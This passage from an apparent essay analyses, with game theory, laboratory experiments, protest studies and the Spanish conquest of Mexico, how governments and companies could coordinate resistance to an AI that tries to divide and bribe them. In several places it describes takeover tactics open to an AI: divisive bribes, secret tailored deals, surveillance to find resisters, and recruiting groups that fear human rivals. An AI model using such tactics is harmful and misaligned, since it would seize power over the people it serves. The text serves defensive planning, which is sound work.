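| **Favoured, challenges** | 8 | 7 |

If the leader exploits both responders, they are in a stag hunt. A challenger risks only 1 and could gain 5, so the required confidence is 1/6, much lower than the 51% in our AI example.

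If the leader exploits one responder and favours the other, the exploited one has the same payoffs as before, but the favoured one does better by acquiescing, whatever the other does. With selfish players in a single round, the exploited responder expects this and acquiesces too. The favoured responder would acquiesce even without the bribe, since being left alone is worth 8 and challenging is worth 7. An AI might likewise divide people just by sparing some of them.

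Together, the two responders get 14 if both challenge and 11 if they let the divisive offer succeed. The exploited one could therefore promise the favoured one 3 for joining a challenge. The exploited responder would then end up with 4 instead of 2, and the favoured one with 10 instead of 9. A binding promise would make the game a stag hunt again. The laboratory game didn't include such payments, and elsewhere a victim might have little left to offer.

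Weingast emphasised repetition. Suppose that both responders challenge whenever the leader exploits anyone, and that if either ever fails to, the leader exploits both from then on and neither resists. A favoured responder who challenges gives up 2 in the current round but gets 8 instead of 2 in every later round. Challenging is worthwhile if the next round counts for at least a quarter as much as the current one, so patient players can deter the leader completely.

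But the same repeated game has other equilibria, including one in which the leader exploits the same responder in every round and nobody resists.

### What happened in the laboratory

Cason and Mui ran the repeated games with 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. For comparison, another 144 students played two versions in which the computer formed new groups of three every round. Those versions were close to a one-shot game because players couldn't expect to meet again. Each student kept the role of leader or responder throughout, and the instructions used neutral labels instead of words like "exploit". Students typically earned US$25 to US$40 at Purdue and A$30 to A$60 at Monash.

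In some versions, each responder could send one private, nonbinding message after the leader moved, saying whether they intended to challenge. The leader knew the responders were exchanging messages but couldn't read them.

Leaders quickly learned not to exploit both responders at once. In the first ten rounds, the responders jointly defeated 69% of such attempts. At that rate, a leader who tries it gets 12 only 31% of the time, for an average of 3.7, which is less than the safe 6. After round ten, 95.5% of all exploitation was divisive.

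Divisive offers were much safer for the leader. In the one-shot game with messages, responders jointly resisted only 12.6% of them. At that rate, the leader averages about 7 points, compared with 6 for exploiting nobody. In this game, a divisive offer gives the leader a higher average than exploiting nobody as long as it fails less than a quarter of the time.

Selfish players would never jointly resist a divisive offer in the one-shot game, so Cason and Mui explain the resistance by assuming that some people dislike the leader profiting from exploitation and will give up money to prevent it. For a favoured player who feels this strongly enough, the game becomes a stag hunt, much as shame at betraying an ally changed the prisoner's dilemma earlier. That player will still challenge only if they believe the victim will too.

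Messages helped because they showed who these people were. Averaged over sessions, they raised joint resistance in the one-shot game from 7.1% to 14.8%. The favoured player's message mattered most. Joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time in every version of the game when only the victim promised to challenge, but between 48% and 70% of the time when both players did.

These promises were informative even though anyone could have lied, because a false promise gained the player nothing. A favoured player who acquiesces gets 9 whether or not the victim challenges. Aumann's objection to empty promises therefore doesn't apply here, though it could if a lone resister had some chance of stopping the AI.

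Repetition without messages modestly reduced exploitation. Leaders exploited someone in 92.5% of rounds in the one-shot game, 79.8% when the same three people played eight rounds together, and 67.4% when they played fifty. When each game had a one-in-eight chance of ending after every round, the rate was 87.9%, not significantly different from the one-shot rate. Messages alone reduced exploitation about as much as repetition alone, to 75.3%. Combining messages with fifty rounds reduced it the most, to 44.3%.

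Results varied widely around the averages, even under the same rules. In the six sessions with fifty rounds and messages, the rate of joint resistance to divisive offers ranged from 0% to 88.9%. People in some groups learned to defend each other, while those in others gave up. A single struggle against an AI could likewise end far from the average of many such struggles.

Resistance also became rarer in the later rounds of each game. Where resistance worked, the leader often stopped making divisive offers, so the later offers were mostly made in groups where it had failed. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people became less willing to resist. *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, a separate experiment in which resistance needed to reach a threshold, also found less successful resistance in later periods.

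### Punishing those who turn down a reward

Repetition had a modest effect, partly because leaders could use it too. If a responder refused a bribe, the leader might make that responder the next victim and bribe the former victim instead.

In an eight-round game, a favoured player who always acquiesces gets 72 points. Suppose this player instead joins the victim's challenge in the first round, and the leader then reverses their roles. If the former victim joins the player's challenge in the second round and the leader gives up exploiting people, the player gets 62 in total. If the former victim accepts the leader's reward instead, the player challenges alone in the second round, acquiesces from then on, and gets only 20. Someone who hates exploitation might give up 10 points to end it but hesitate to risk losing 52.

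Many leaders turned on favoured players who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games where exploitation persisted for at least six rounds. In nine of them, only the favoured player resisted the leader's first divisive offer, and in eight of those nine the leader made that player the next victim. In thirteen others, both players resisted the first offer, and the leader turned on the favoured player in ten. These counts leave out the games where resistance soon ended exploitation, so they overstate how often retaliation follows resistance. But an analysis of all the repeated games found that leaders were more likely to switch victims after a favoured player resisted.

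Refusing the reward exposed a player to punishment, but it often helped stop the leader. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried a divisive offer but later stopped exploiting anyone for at least half of the rounds, including the last. The favoured player had resisted in 26 of these games.

To test whether the threat of punishment was deterring resistance, Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels every round in some eight-round games. The same three people still played together, but the leader could no longer tell which responder had refused the last reward. Without messages, favoured players resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. This is the best evidence that fear of being singled out mattered, because the payoffs and the length of the game stayed the same. At that rate of joint resistance, a divisive offer is barely more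 profitable for the leader than leaving everyone alone.

An AI could make the same threat to governments by telling B that if it refuses, A will get the offer and B will suffer the consequences. B then has to consider whether A would join it in resisting now and whether A would turn down the reward later. Keeping refusals secret would protect B, but it would also make it harder for A to learn that B could be trusted. The laboratory responders avoided this conflict when they could see each other's choices and the leader couldn't identify them.

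### Talking freely, and talking while the leader listens

Responders who can send only "I will challenge" or "I won't" can't give reasons. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), responders could write whatever they liked, and joint resistance to divisive offers rose to 58%, from 15% under more restricted communication. At that rate, a leader who makes a divisive offer earns an average of only 3.4 and would do much better by exploiting nobody.

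Free-form chat also gave players several chances to state their intentions, but this accounted for less of the improvement than the freedom to write their own messages. Letting governments register only whether they intend to resist may therefore help much less than a conversation in which a victim can appeal to fairness and the other side can explain its doubts.

All of this assumes that the leader can't read the responders' messages. The one-shot games came from an earlier experiment, published in 2007, that also tested what happened when leaders could. Responders wrote different messages when they knew the leader would see them. Leaders used what they read to decide whom to exploit, so communication that helps people find allies can also help a ruler identify those most likely to resist.

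Cason and Mui argue that this gives rulers a motive to watch their subjects' conversations. They mention China's requirement that microblog users prove their identity before posting, and disputes over employers who monitor workers' messages about trade unions. They also think a ruler has reason to fear non-political clubs and cafés, because people there can learn which of their neighbours would stand up for others.

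### From three students to an AI

The experiments show that people respond to divisive offers roughly as the theory predicts, but their percentages are a poor guide to how many people would resist an AI.

The students had little to lose. A responder who challenged alone got 1 point instead of 2 in one of about fifty rounds, and two challengers were certain to win. People who resist an AI could lose their freedom or their lives, and might fail even if everyone joined them. Resistance was high when the leader exploited both players, but in that stag hunt each player needed to be only 1/6 sure of the other. That result is weak evidence about how people would act if they needed to be 51% or 74% sure of each other. Larger risks may also weaken the moral motives that led people to resist divisive offers, just as higher costs made people less willing to help in the earlier volunteering experiment.

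Some differences point the other way. A favoured student knew that the reward was real and that the leader couldn't take it back, whereas a group that helps an AI has to worry about what the AI will do after it wins. The student also only had to keep quiet, and many people who would quietly accept a benefit might refuse to hand over computers or weapons. The instructions described the game neutrally, so nobody was asked to betray humanity.

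The players in an AI crisis would mostly be organisations, which may not behave like individual students. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, tested part of this by replacing each individual with a group that decided together. Leaders made divisive offers and responders resisted as often as when they played as individuals, and communication again helped. This makes it less likely that the results depend on people deciding alone. But a government also has rivals, voters and officials with interests of their own, and the AI could bribe the officials directly.

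The largest difference from the laboratory games is the leader. A student leader had four possible moves, paid a fixed bribe and usually couldn't see the responders' messages. An AI with access to phones, company networks and government systems might know what each group was planning and which of its members had doubts. Shuffled labels and private chat were two of the most effective protections in the laboratory, and both depended on hiding information from the leader. If an AI can get that information anyway, resistance might fall back towards the rates seen without these protections. It might fall even lower, since people who expect surveillance may stop looking for allies.

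An AI could also adjust its offers to what each group would accept. If one company would help it for a reward worth 3 and another only for 7, a single offer that both would accept would have to be 7 each, or 14 in total, while separate offers would total 10. If a group refused, the AI could offer something the group wanted more, such as a cure for a leader's illness or help against a hated rival.

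Tailored treatment might also distort people's judgement of the AI. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) studies citizens who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel, and who judge the government by private signals such as their own welfare. A group that the AI treats well gets a good signal even if the AI is treating others terribly. The group may then underestimate both the danger and how many others are ready to resist. People could correct this by sharing their experiences, so an AI would have reason to keep its deals secret.

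An AI that stops its helpers from talking to each other makes it harder for them to organise against it, but also gives each of them less reason to believe its offer. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who has won is tempted not to pay past supporters, and that a leader can recruit more supporters if they can talk to each other and desert together when the leader cheats one of them.

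## Testing which game people are in and choosing a remedy

If a government accepts an AI's offer, its choice alone doesn't show which game it was in. It may have wanted the reward whatever others did, or it may have wanted to resist but doubted that anyone would join it. Penalties might have changed its mind in the first case, while a reliable ally might have done so in the second. People who want to prevent such deals need to know which case applies before the AI makes its offer.

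### Changing what people expect

The most direct test is to change what people believe about others' resistance and see what they do. If they resist more when they expect others to resist, the situation resembles a stag hunt. If they resist less, it resembles chicken. If their behavior doesn't change, either siding with the AI or resisting it may be the dominant strategy.

The payoffs explain why this works. If A thinks B will resist with probability p, A's gain from resisting instead of siding with the AI is

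p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S)

Suppose A sides with the AI when p is low and resists when p is high. The gain from resisting must then be negative when p is 0 and positive when p is 1, so P is greater than S and R is greater than T, as in a stag hunt. If A instead resists when p is low and sides with the AI when p is high, the payoffs are those of chicken. The test doesn't compare R with P, so it can't show whether the groups would rather both resist than both side with the AI.

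A result of no change is harder to interpret. In the worked stag hunt, a group resists only if it is at least 51% sure that the other will, so raising its confidence from 20% to 45% would leave it siding with the AI, just as it would if siding with the AI were its dominant strategy. In the worked case of chicken, a group resists until it is about 90% sure that the other will, so raising its confidence from 40% to 80% would make no difference either. Only a large change in beliefs can rule these games out.

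The starting point also matters in a crowd. In the earlier example where 60 people out of 100 can stop the AI, one person's chance of deciding the outcome peaks at about 8%, when each of the others has just under a 60% chance of resisting, and falls to 0.7% when each has a 70% chance. So the same people may resist more after hearing that others are more likely to resist, and then resist less after hearing more such news. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two groups who don't know how many protesters it takes to succeed. Whether the other group's participation encourages or discourages people depends on whether it makes their own more or less likely to matter.

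An average result can also hide differences between people. Suppose everyone has the payoffs of the worked prisoner's dilemma but also feels some shame at helping the AI, in amounts spread evenly across the population from 0 to 2. People whose shame is below 0.4 always side with the AI, those above 1.1 always resist, and those in between are in a stag hunt. If everyone's estimate of the chance that others will resist rises from 20% to 80%, the share of people who resist rises from 52% to 73%. An observer might conclude that the population is in a stag hunt, when only 35% of it is. The 20% who always side with the AI would resist only if their payoffs changed, and the other 45% would resist anyway.

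### A march in Hong Kong

Opponents of Chinese rule used to march through Hong Kong every year on 1 July. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran a belief test before the 2016 march. A week beforehand, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and had them estimate the share of other students in the survey who planned to. The day before the march, they told about two-thirds of the students, chosen at random, that the true share was 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

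Students who had guessed too low now expected a larger turnout than similar students who didn't receive the figure, and those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one. The reported percentages imply these numbers of marchers:

| Earlier guess | Effect of the figure on expected turnout | Marched without seeing the figure | Marched after seeing the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 17%** | Up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
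| **Above 17%** | Down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march if they expected others to march, as in chicken. Across both groups, each additional percentage point of turnout that a student expected lowered their own chance of marching by about half a percentage point.

Only 37 students marched, so the size of the effect could have changed substantially if a few students had decided differently. The drop in the first row is only weakly significant. But the effects in the two rows support each other, and the most obvious flaws in the design would have produced the opposite result. A student who took a surprisingly high figure as a hint from the researchers, or as a sign that the cause was good, would have become more likely to march.

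Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. A march may need a certain number of people to win a concession or show that the movement is still strong, and beyond that number one more person adds little. Students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And joining a small march proves one's commitment to radical friends better than joining a large one. Only the first reason is the free-riding usually associated with chicken. The second could matter a great deal with an AI that ignored isolated resisters but attacked any coalition large enough to threaten it.

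The march also showed that people's stated plans can be a poor guide to what they will do. Of the students, 17% had planned to go, but only 3% went. Part of the reason may be that a bookseller who was supposed to lead the march pulled out that morning because he feared for his safety. A government that relied on pledges to resist an AI might also find that fewer people resisted than had pledged to.

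### Different protests, different answers

A study of a climate protest in Germany found the same pattern as in Hong Kong. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in the country's four largest cities before and after the global climate strike of September 2019, and gave some respondents information that changed their expectations of turnout. For the average person, expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher lowered the chance of taking part by 0.67 percentage points. Party campaigners can react in the same way. In an experiment by Hermle and colleagues, canvassers did less when they learned that others were doing more than they had thought, and the effect was larger among those with weaker social ties to the party.

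But similar news can encourage one group and discourage another. The far-right party AfD held rallies in Berlin in 2018 and in Erfurt in 2019, and left-wing groups organised counterprotests. Before both events, researchers showed likely participants on each side either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout (10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin). A high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters 6.1 points less likely to say they would go. It made counterprotesters 5.8 points more likely to say so, which is how people behave in a stag hunt. The counterprotesters also knew more people in their movement than the AfD supporters did, had protested more often and were more likely to find protests fun. Forecasts for the opposing side had no clear effect on either group.

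These results fit Chong's argument that communities can turn free-riders into people who want to take part if others do. They also suggest that resistance to an AI could resemble a stag hunt among close allies and chicken among strangers, even when the AI and its offers are the same.

Waldzus and Cidades (2025), in *Others Go, Shall I?*, ran two experiments on housing protests in Portugal, with 235 and 330 people. Hearing that others were taking part strengthened people's identification with the cause, their sense of injustice and their belief that protest could work. These effects increased their willingness to join, but their overall willingness didn't change, which suggests that something else, such as feeling less needed, offset the increase. So finding no change in willingness doesn't prove that either choice is dominant.

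People may also change their minds about a movement without doing anything more for it. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) found that people who learned about high turnout thought the movement was more effective, but their attitudes and voting intentions stayed the same. How much an action demands of people matters too. In *Activating Change*, an online experiment with nearly 2,000 Indian men, information about a social problem and about others' willingness to act led more people to sign a petition but didn't increase donations.

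Accurate information about other people isn't always encouraging. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), a news report, describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. People often underestimated how many others supported climate action but overestimated how much others were doing. If the same is true of resistance to an AI, accurate information would reassure people about others' opinions but disappoint them about others' actions. The disappointment could matter more in a stag hunt, where people's willingness to act depends on whether they expect others to act.

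Baumert and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Collective Action*, have registered a plan to repeat the Hong Kong test with about 3,000 university students in Nairobi, if protests occur during the study. Some students will also learn what their peers think of people who protest. This should help separate concern about reputation from beliefs about turnout, which the earlier experiments couldn't fully do.

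### From protests to an AI takeover

The students in Hong Kong could march or stay home, and nobody paid them to stay home. People facing an AI could also take a reward for helping it. If the reward were large enough, people who had behaved as if they were playing chicken might never resist, but we can't learn from a protest how large it would have to be.

The protests were also part of long-running movements, so people who missed one could go to the next. Cantoni and colleagues expect the opposite result in a single uprising that will either bring down a regime or end in defeat, because a large crowd is then people's best protection and nobody expects to join next year instead. A decisive struggle against an AI would be more like this. If they are right, their experiment is a poor guide to that struggle, though a better one to the earlier stages, when many small acts of resistance might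 slow the AI down.

A march also depends on thousands of individuals, so one more marcher hardly ever decides the outcome. Stopping an AI might depend on a few governments and companies, in which case one more government joining could determine whether the effort succeeds.

A better test would involve the organisations themselves. Suppose fifty companies with large data centres are invited to a joint shutdown exercise, which is expensive because each must turn off real machines for a day. The organisers could tell a randomly chosen half how many others have signed up, and compare how many companies in each half take part. The sign-up figures would have to be true, since one exposed lie could destroy the trust that people would need later. To imitate the AI's offer, the organisers could also pay companies that decline. The exercise would still be much less dangerous than real resistance, but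 it would measure an expensive decision by the relevant organisations.

People may not answer honestly if a survey asks whether they would take an AI's money. The list experiment used by Cantoni and colleagues could help. In it, people say only how many statements on a list apply to them, not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a sensitive statement shows roughly how many people agree with it. When asked directly, 22% of the students said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, but the estimate from the list experiment was about 39%. For three other attitudes, including support for independence, the two methods gave similar answers.

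### Did the allies of Cortés betray a common cause?

Carl Shulman and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have both used the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent for an AI takeover. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) reports that Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so around 99% of his army was not Spanish. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI wouldn't need overwhelming technology to take over if it could divide people as skilfully as Cortés did. People with AI advisers might defeat everyone else and then find that the advisers had become the real rulers.

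The story sounds like a prisoner's dilemma in which the peoples of Mexico could have driven out the Spaniards together but betrayed each other for private gain. To check this, we need to know whether Cortés's allies would have preferred a joint victory that left the Aztecs in power.

The most important ally, Tlaxcala, probably wouldn't have. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an article in an undergraduate history journal, describes it as an independent enemy that the Aztecs had been trying to conquer since the 1480s, whereas Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. Gardiner sides with the historian Barry Isaac, who argued that the Aztecs were often making real attempts at annexation, against historians who have seen these wars largely as ritual combat. Isaac's argument involves thousands of reported casualties in battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517, the last only two years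 before Cortés landed. People also identified with their own city-state and not with Mexico as a whole, so it is hard to say what common cause Tlaxcala could have betrayed.

In our payoff model's worked stag hunt, stopping the stronger party was worth 10 to each group. Suppose stopping the Spaniards was worth only 3 to Tlaxcala, because the Aztecs would then have remained a threat. If everything else stays the same, R is 1.6, T is 2.1, P is 2 and S is −3.3. Tlaxcala's payoffs are then those of a deadlock, even though joint resistance would have had an 80% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but their order seems more plausible than that of a prisoner's dilemma.

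The Aztecs mostly left local governments in place in the cities they ruled, demanded tribute and relied on fear of their army to keep people obedient. Gardiner argues that this worked until Spanish weapons and disease made Aztec power look beatable. If so, these cities may have been in a stag hunt over whether to rebel, and the Spaniards gave them a reason to think that others would rebel too. According to Kokotajlo, many cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to stay neutral, and some joined Cortés but later deserted him. The cities evidently differed in their payoffs or in their estimates of who would win.

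As Kokotajlo notes, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies. Suppose Tlaxcala had foreseen this and valued the reward at 1 instead of 2. T would then have been 1.2 and P 1, so Tlaxcala would have been in a stag hunt. But to choose resistance, it would have had to be 91% sure that the Aztecs would fight alongside it. After decades of war it had little reason to trust them that much, so even an accurate warning about the Spaniards might not have persuaded it to resist.

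A common objection to this precedent is that disease defeated the Aztecs. Smallpox killed many people on all sides and threw the region into chaos. Kokotajlo at first limited the argument to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that limit after reading three history books. Kokotajlo also points out that plague played no part in the Portuguese conquests around the Indian Ocean at about the same time, which is a fair reply to the claim that small forces can't conquer large regions without an epidemic. But we don't know how many cities would have joined Cortés if the Aztecs had remained healthy. An AI with no equivalent way to weaken its opponents might find fewer allies than Cortés did.

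The sources also make it hard to know what the allies wanted. Spanish writers had reasons to present the conquest as a just war. Gardiner relies mainly on the Florentine Codex, which Nahua scholars wrote under a Spanish friar's supervision in the decades after the conquest. The historian Matthew Restall, who rejects the traditional story of the conquest altogether, has warned that the codex reflects the grievances of one city, Tlatelolco.

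If this reading is right, an AI would do best to look for groups like Tlaxcala, which care more about defeating a human rival than about stopping the AI. Appeals to human solidarity would probably not persuade these groups to resist the AI, but a credible guarantee of protection from their rival might, because it would make a shared victory over the AI worth more to them.

### One penalty in four games

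A remedy that is decisive in one game can be almost useless in another. Suppose people impose a penalty of 2 on any group that sides with the AI, either immediately or only after a human victory. The table shows the effect of each timing in the four worked cases.

| Original game | Penalty of 2 after a human victory | Immediate penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | Resisting is dominant | Resisting is dominant |
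| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Stag hunt, required confidence 79% | Resisting is dominant |
| **Stag hunt** | Required confidence falls from 51% to 50% | Required confidence falls from 51% to 29% |
| **Deadlock** | Siding is still dominant | Stag hunt, required confidence 90% |

A penalty imposed after a human victory takes effect only if the AI loses. In chicken, a lone resister has a 70% chance of success, so the penalty lowers T from 7.6 to 6.2, below the 7.2 that a group would get by resisting too.

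In the prisoner's dilemma, that chance is only 35%. With the penalty, a group gains just 0.3 by joining another that resists and still loses 1.1 by resisting alone, so each group has to be very sure that the other will resist.

In the stag hunt, the AI defeats a lone resister 90% of the time, so its helpers have little to fear. A government that had seen the penalty work in chicken could waste months negotiating a similar one here, when a public pledge or better protection for resisters would help much more.

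### What each remedy does

The effects of reassurance and burden-sharing depend just as much on the game. The table compares all three remedies and gives one way each can backfire.

| | Enforcement | Reassurance | Burden-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Creates a stag hunt or makes resisting dominant | No effect until the payoffs change | Works if helpers of the AI have to compensate resisters |
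| **Stag hunt** | Immediate penalties help, later ones barely do | Can be enough by itself | Can settle whose plan to follow, but a single resister will probably fail |
| **Chicken** | Even a small penalty can make resisting dominant | Can lead each group to leave the job to the other | Decides who resists and what the others pay |
| **Deadlock** | Must usually come from outside the game | No effect | The groups have no reason to agree to it |
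| **How it can backfire** | A harsh threat suggests that many are siding with the AI | Broken pledges destroy trust | The AI learns whom to bribe or attack |

Compensation can solve a prisoner's dilemma if it is binding. Suppose both groups leave a deposit with a third party. If only one resists, it receives a payment from the other's deposit. The payment has to be as large as an immediate penalty would be. But when both groups side with the AI, neither pays, so the third party never has to punish everyone at once.

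Threatening penalties can weaken resistance by making people trust each other less. They may reason that a government wouldn't announce severe penalties unless many of its citizens or allies were tempted to help the AI. In the stag hunt, suppose A is 52% sure that B will resist, which is just enough for A to resist too. A penalty of 2 lowers the required confidence to 50%, but if announcing it also lowers A's confidence to 49%, A will side with the AI. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on penalties long before an AI makes any offers, when a new law wouldn't suggest that anyone had already accepted one.

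Reassurance carries a different risk, because public pledges create expectations that people may not meet. If 17% of a population promise to resist and only 3% do, the next campaign will have to persuade people who remember the broken promises. Asking for a small action that people can take immediately is safer than asking them to promise what they will do in an emergency.

In chicken, naming a single resister makes it easier for the AI to buy off resistance. A group would rather resist alone than accept any reward below 5.8, so if both groups are ready to act, the AI has to offer each of them more than that. If the groups have agreed that only A will resist, the AI can concentrate on bribing A. B could still step in if it found out in time that A had backed out, so the agreement should require A to prove regularly that it still intends to resist.

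### When nobody is sure of the game

Governments will rarely know the odds and rewards well enough to tell similar games apart, but they can still look for remedies that work in several games. Suppose each group thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will resist, and a public campaign could raise this to 95%. The table shows what a group would do in each worked case.

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Deadlock |
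|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | Side | Side | Resist | Side |
| **Reassurance only** | Resist | Side | Side | Side |
| **Penalty of 2 after victory only** | Side | Side | Resist | Side |
| **Reassurance and penalty after victory** | Resist | Resist | Resist | Side |
| **Reassurance and immediate penalty of 2** | Resist | Resist | Resist | Resist |

Reassurance alone makes things worse in chicken, and a penalty after victory changes nothing by itself, but the two together work in three of the four games. The penalty removes the temptation to leave the resisting to others, which makes it safe to tell everyone that others will resist. The penalties should therefore be in place before the pledges become public. The result depends on very high trust. At 75% trust, the penalty after victory would no longer be enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

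Improving the chance that a joint effort succeeds also helps in all four cases. In the stag hunt, an extra ten percentage points would lower the required confidence from 51% to 44%. The earlier calculations showed that an extra five or ten points can change the other three games. Joint shutdown plans and secure ways to communicate are therefore worth developing before anyone knows which game people are in.

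To choose more precisely, planners could ask the following questions in this order:

1. **Who decides?** If an AI could bribe a president or a chief executive, that person's payoffs matter as well as the organisation's.
2. **What could one group achieve alone, and what could all of them achieve together?** Engineers and independent evaluators can estimate this without knowing anyone's loyalties. If one group would probably succeed, chicken is a serious possibility. If the groups plainly need each other, a stag hunt is more likely.
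3. **Would each group rather that everyone resisted than that everyone sided with the AI?** If not, it may trust a false promise, consider resistance hopeless, or fear a human rival more than the AI. Evidence about the promise, a better plan or a guarantee against the rival should come before any attempt at reassurance.
4. **Would it resist if it were certain that the others would?** If not, it needs a penalty or compensation.
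5. **Would it resist if it were certain that the others wouldn't?** If so, planners should agree on who acts and when. If not, they should find out how sure the group is of the others and how sure it would have to be.

The last two questions compare R with T and S with P. Groups have reasons to lie about both, so planners should check the answers against behaviour. A group that says it would resist should be willing to put down a deposit that it would lose if it helped the AI, and to take part in expensive exercises. A group that refuses may just be short of money, but planners should still trust its answer less.

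When groups give different answers, the remedy for one may have to start with another. Suppose A has stag hunt payoffs and needs to be 51% sure that B will resist, but thinks there is a 30% chance that B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will side with the AI whatever happens. A then has to be 73% sure that B will resist if it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. If A puts the chance of a prisoner's dilemma at 50%, even certainty that B would otherwise resist is not enough. An immediate penalty of more than 1.1 on B for siding with the AI would reassure A, because B would then resist even if it had the payoffs of the worked prisoner's dilemma.

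In larger populations, planners could combine remedies in a similar way. They could name the people willing to start, compensate them, and penalise those who would otherwise drop out once others joined. In the earlier example of 100 people, the 20 who started the resistance left when 50 others joined, and the effort fell ten people short, so keeping half of the starters would have been enough.

Planners should ask the second question again whenever the AI gains new capabilities or new allies, since either can change the game.
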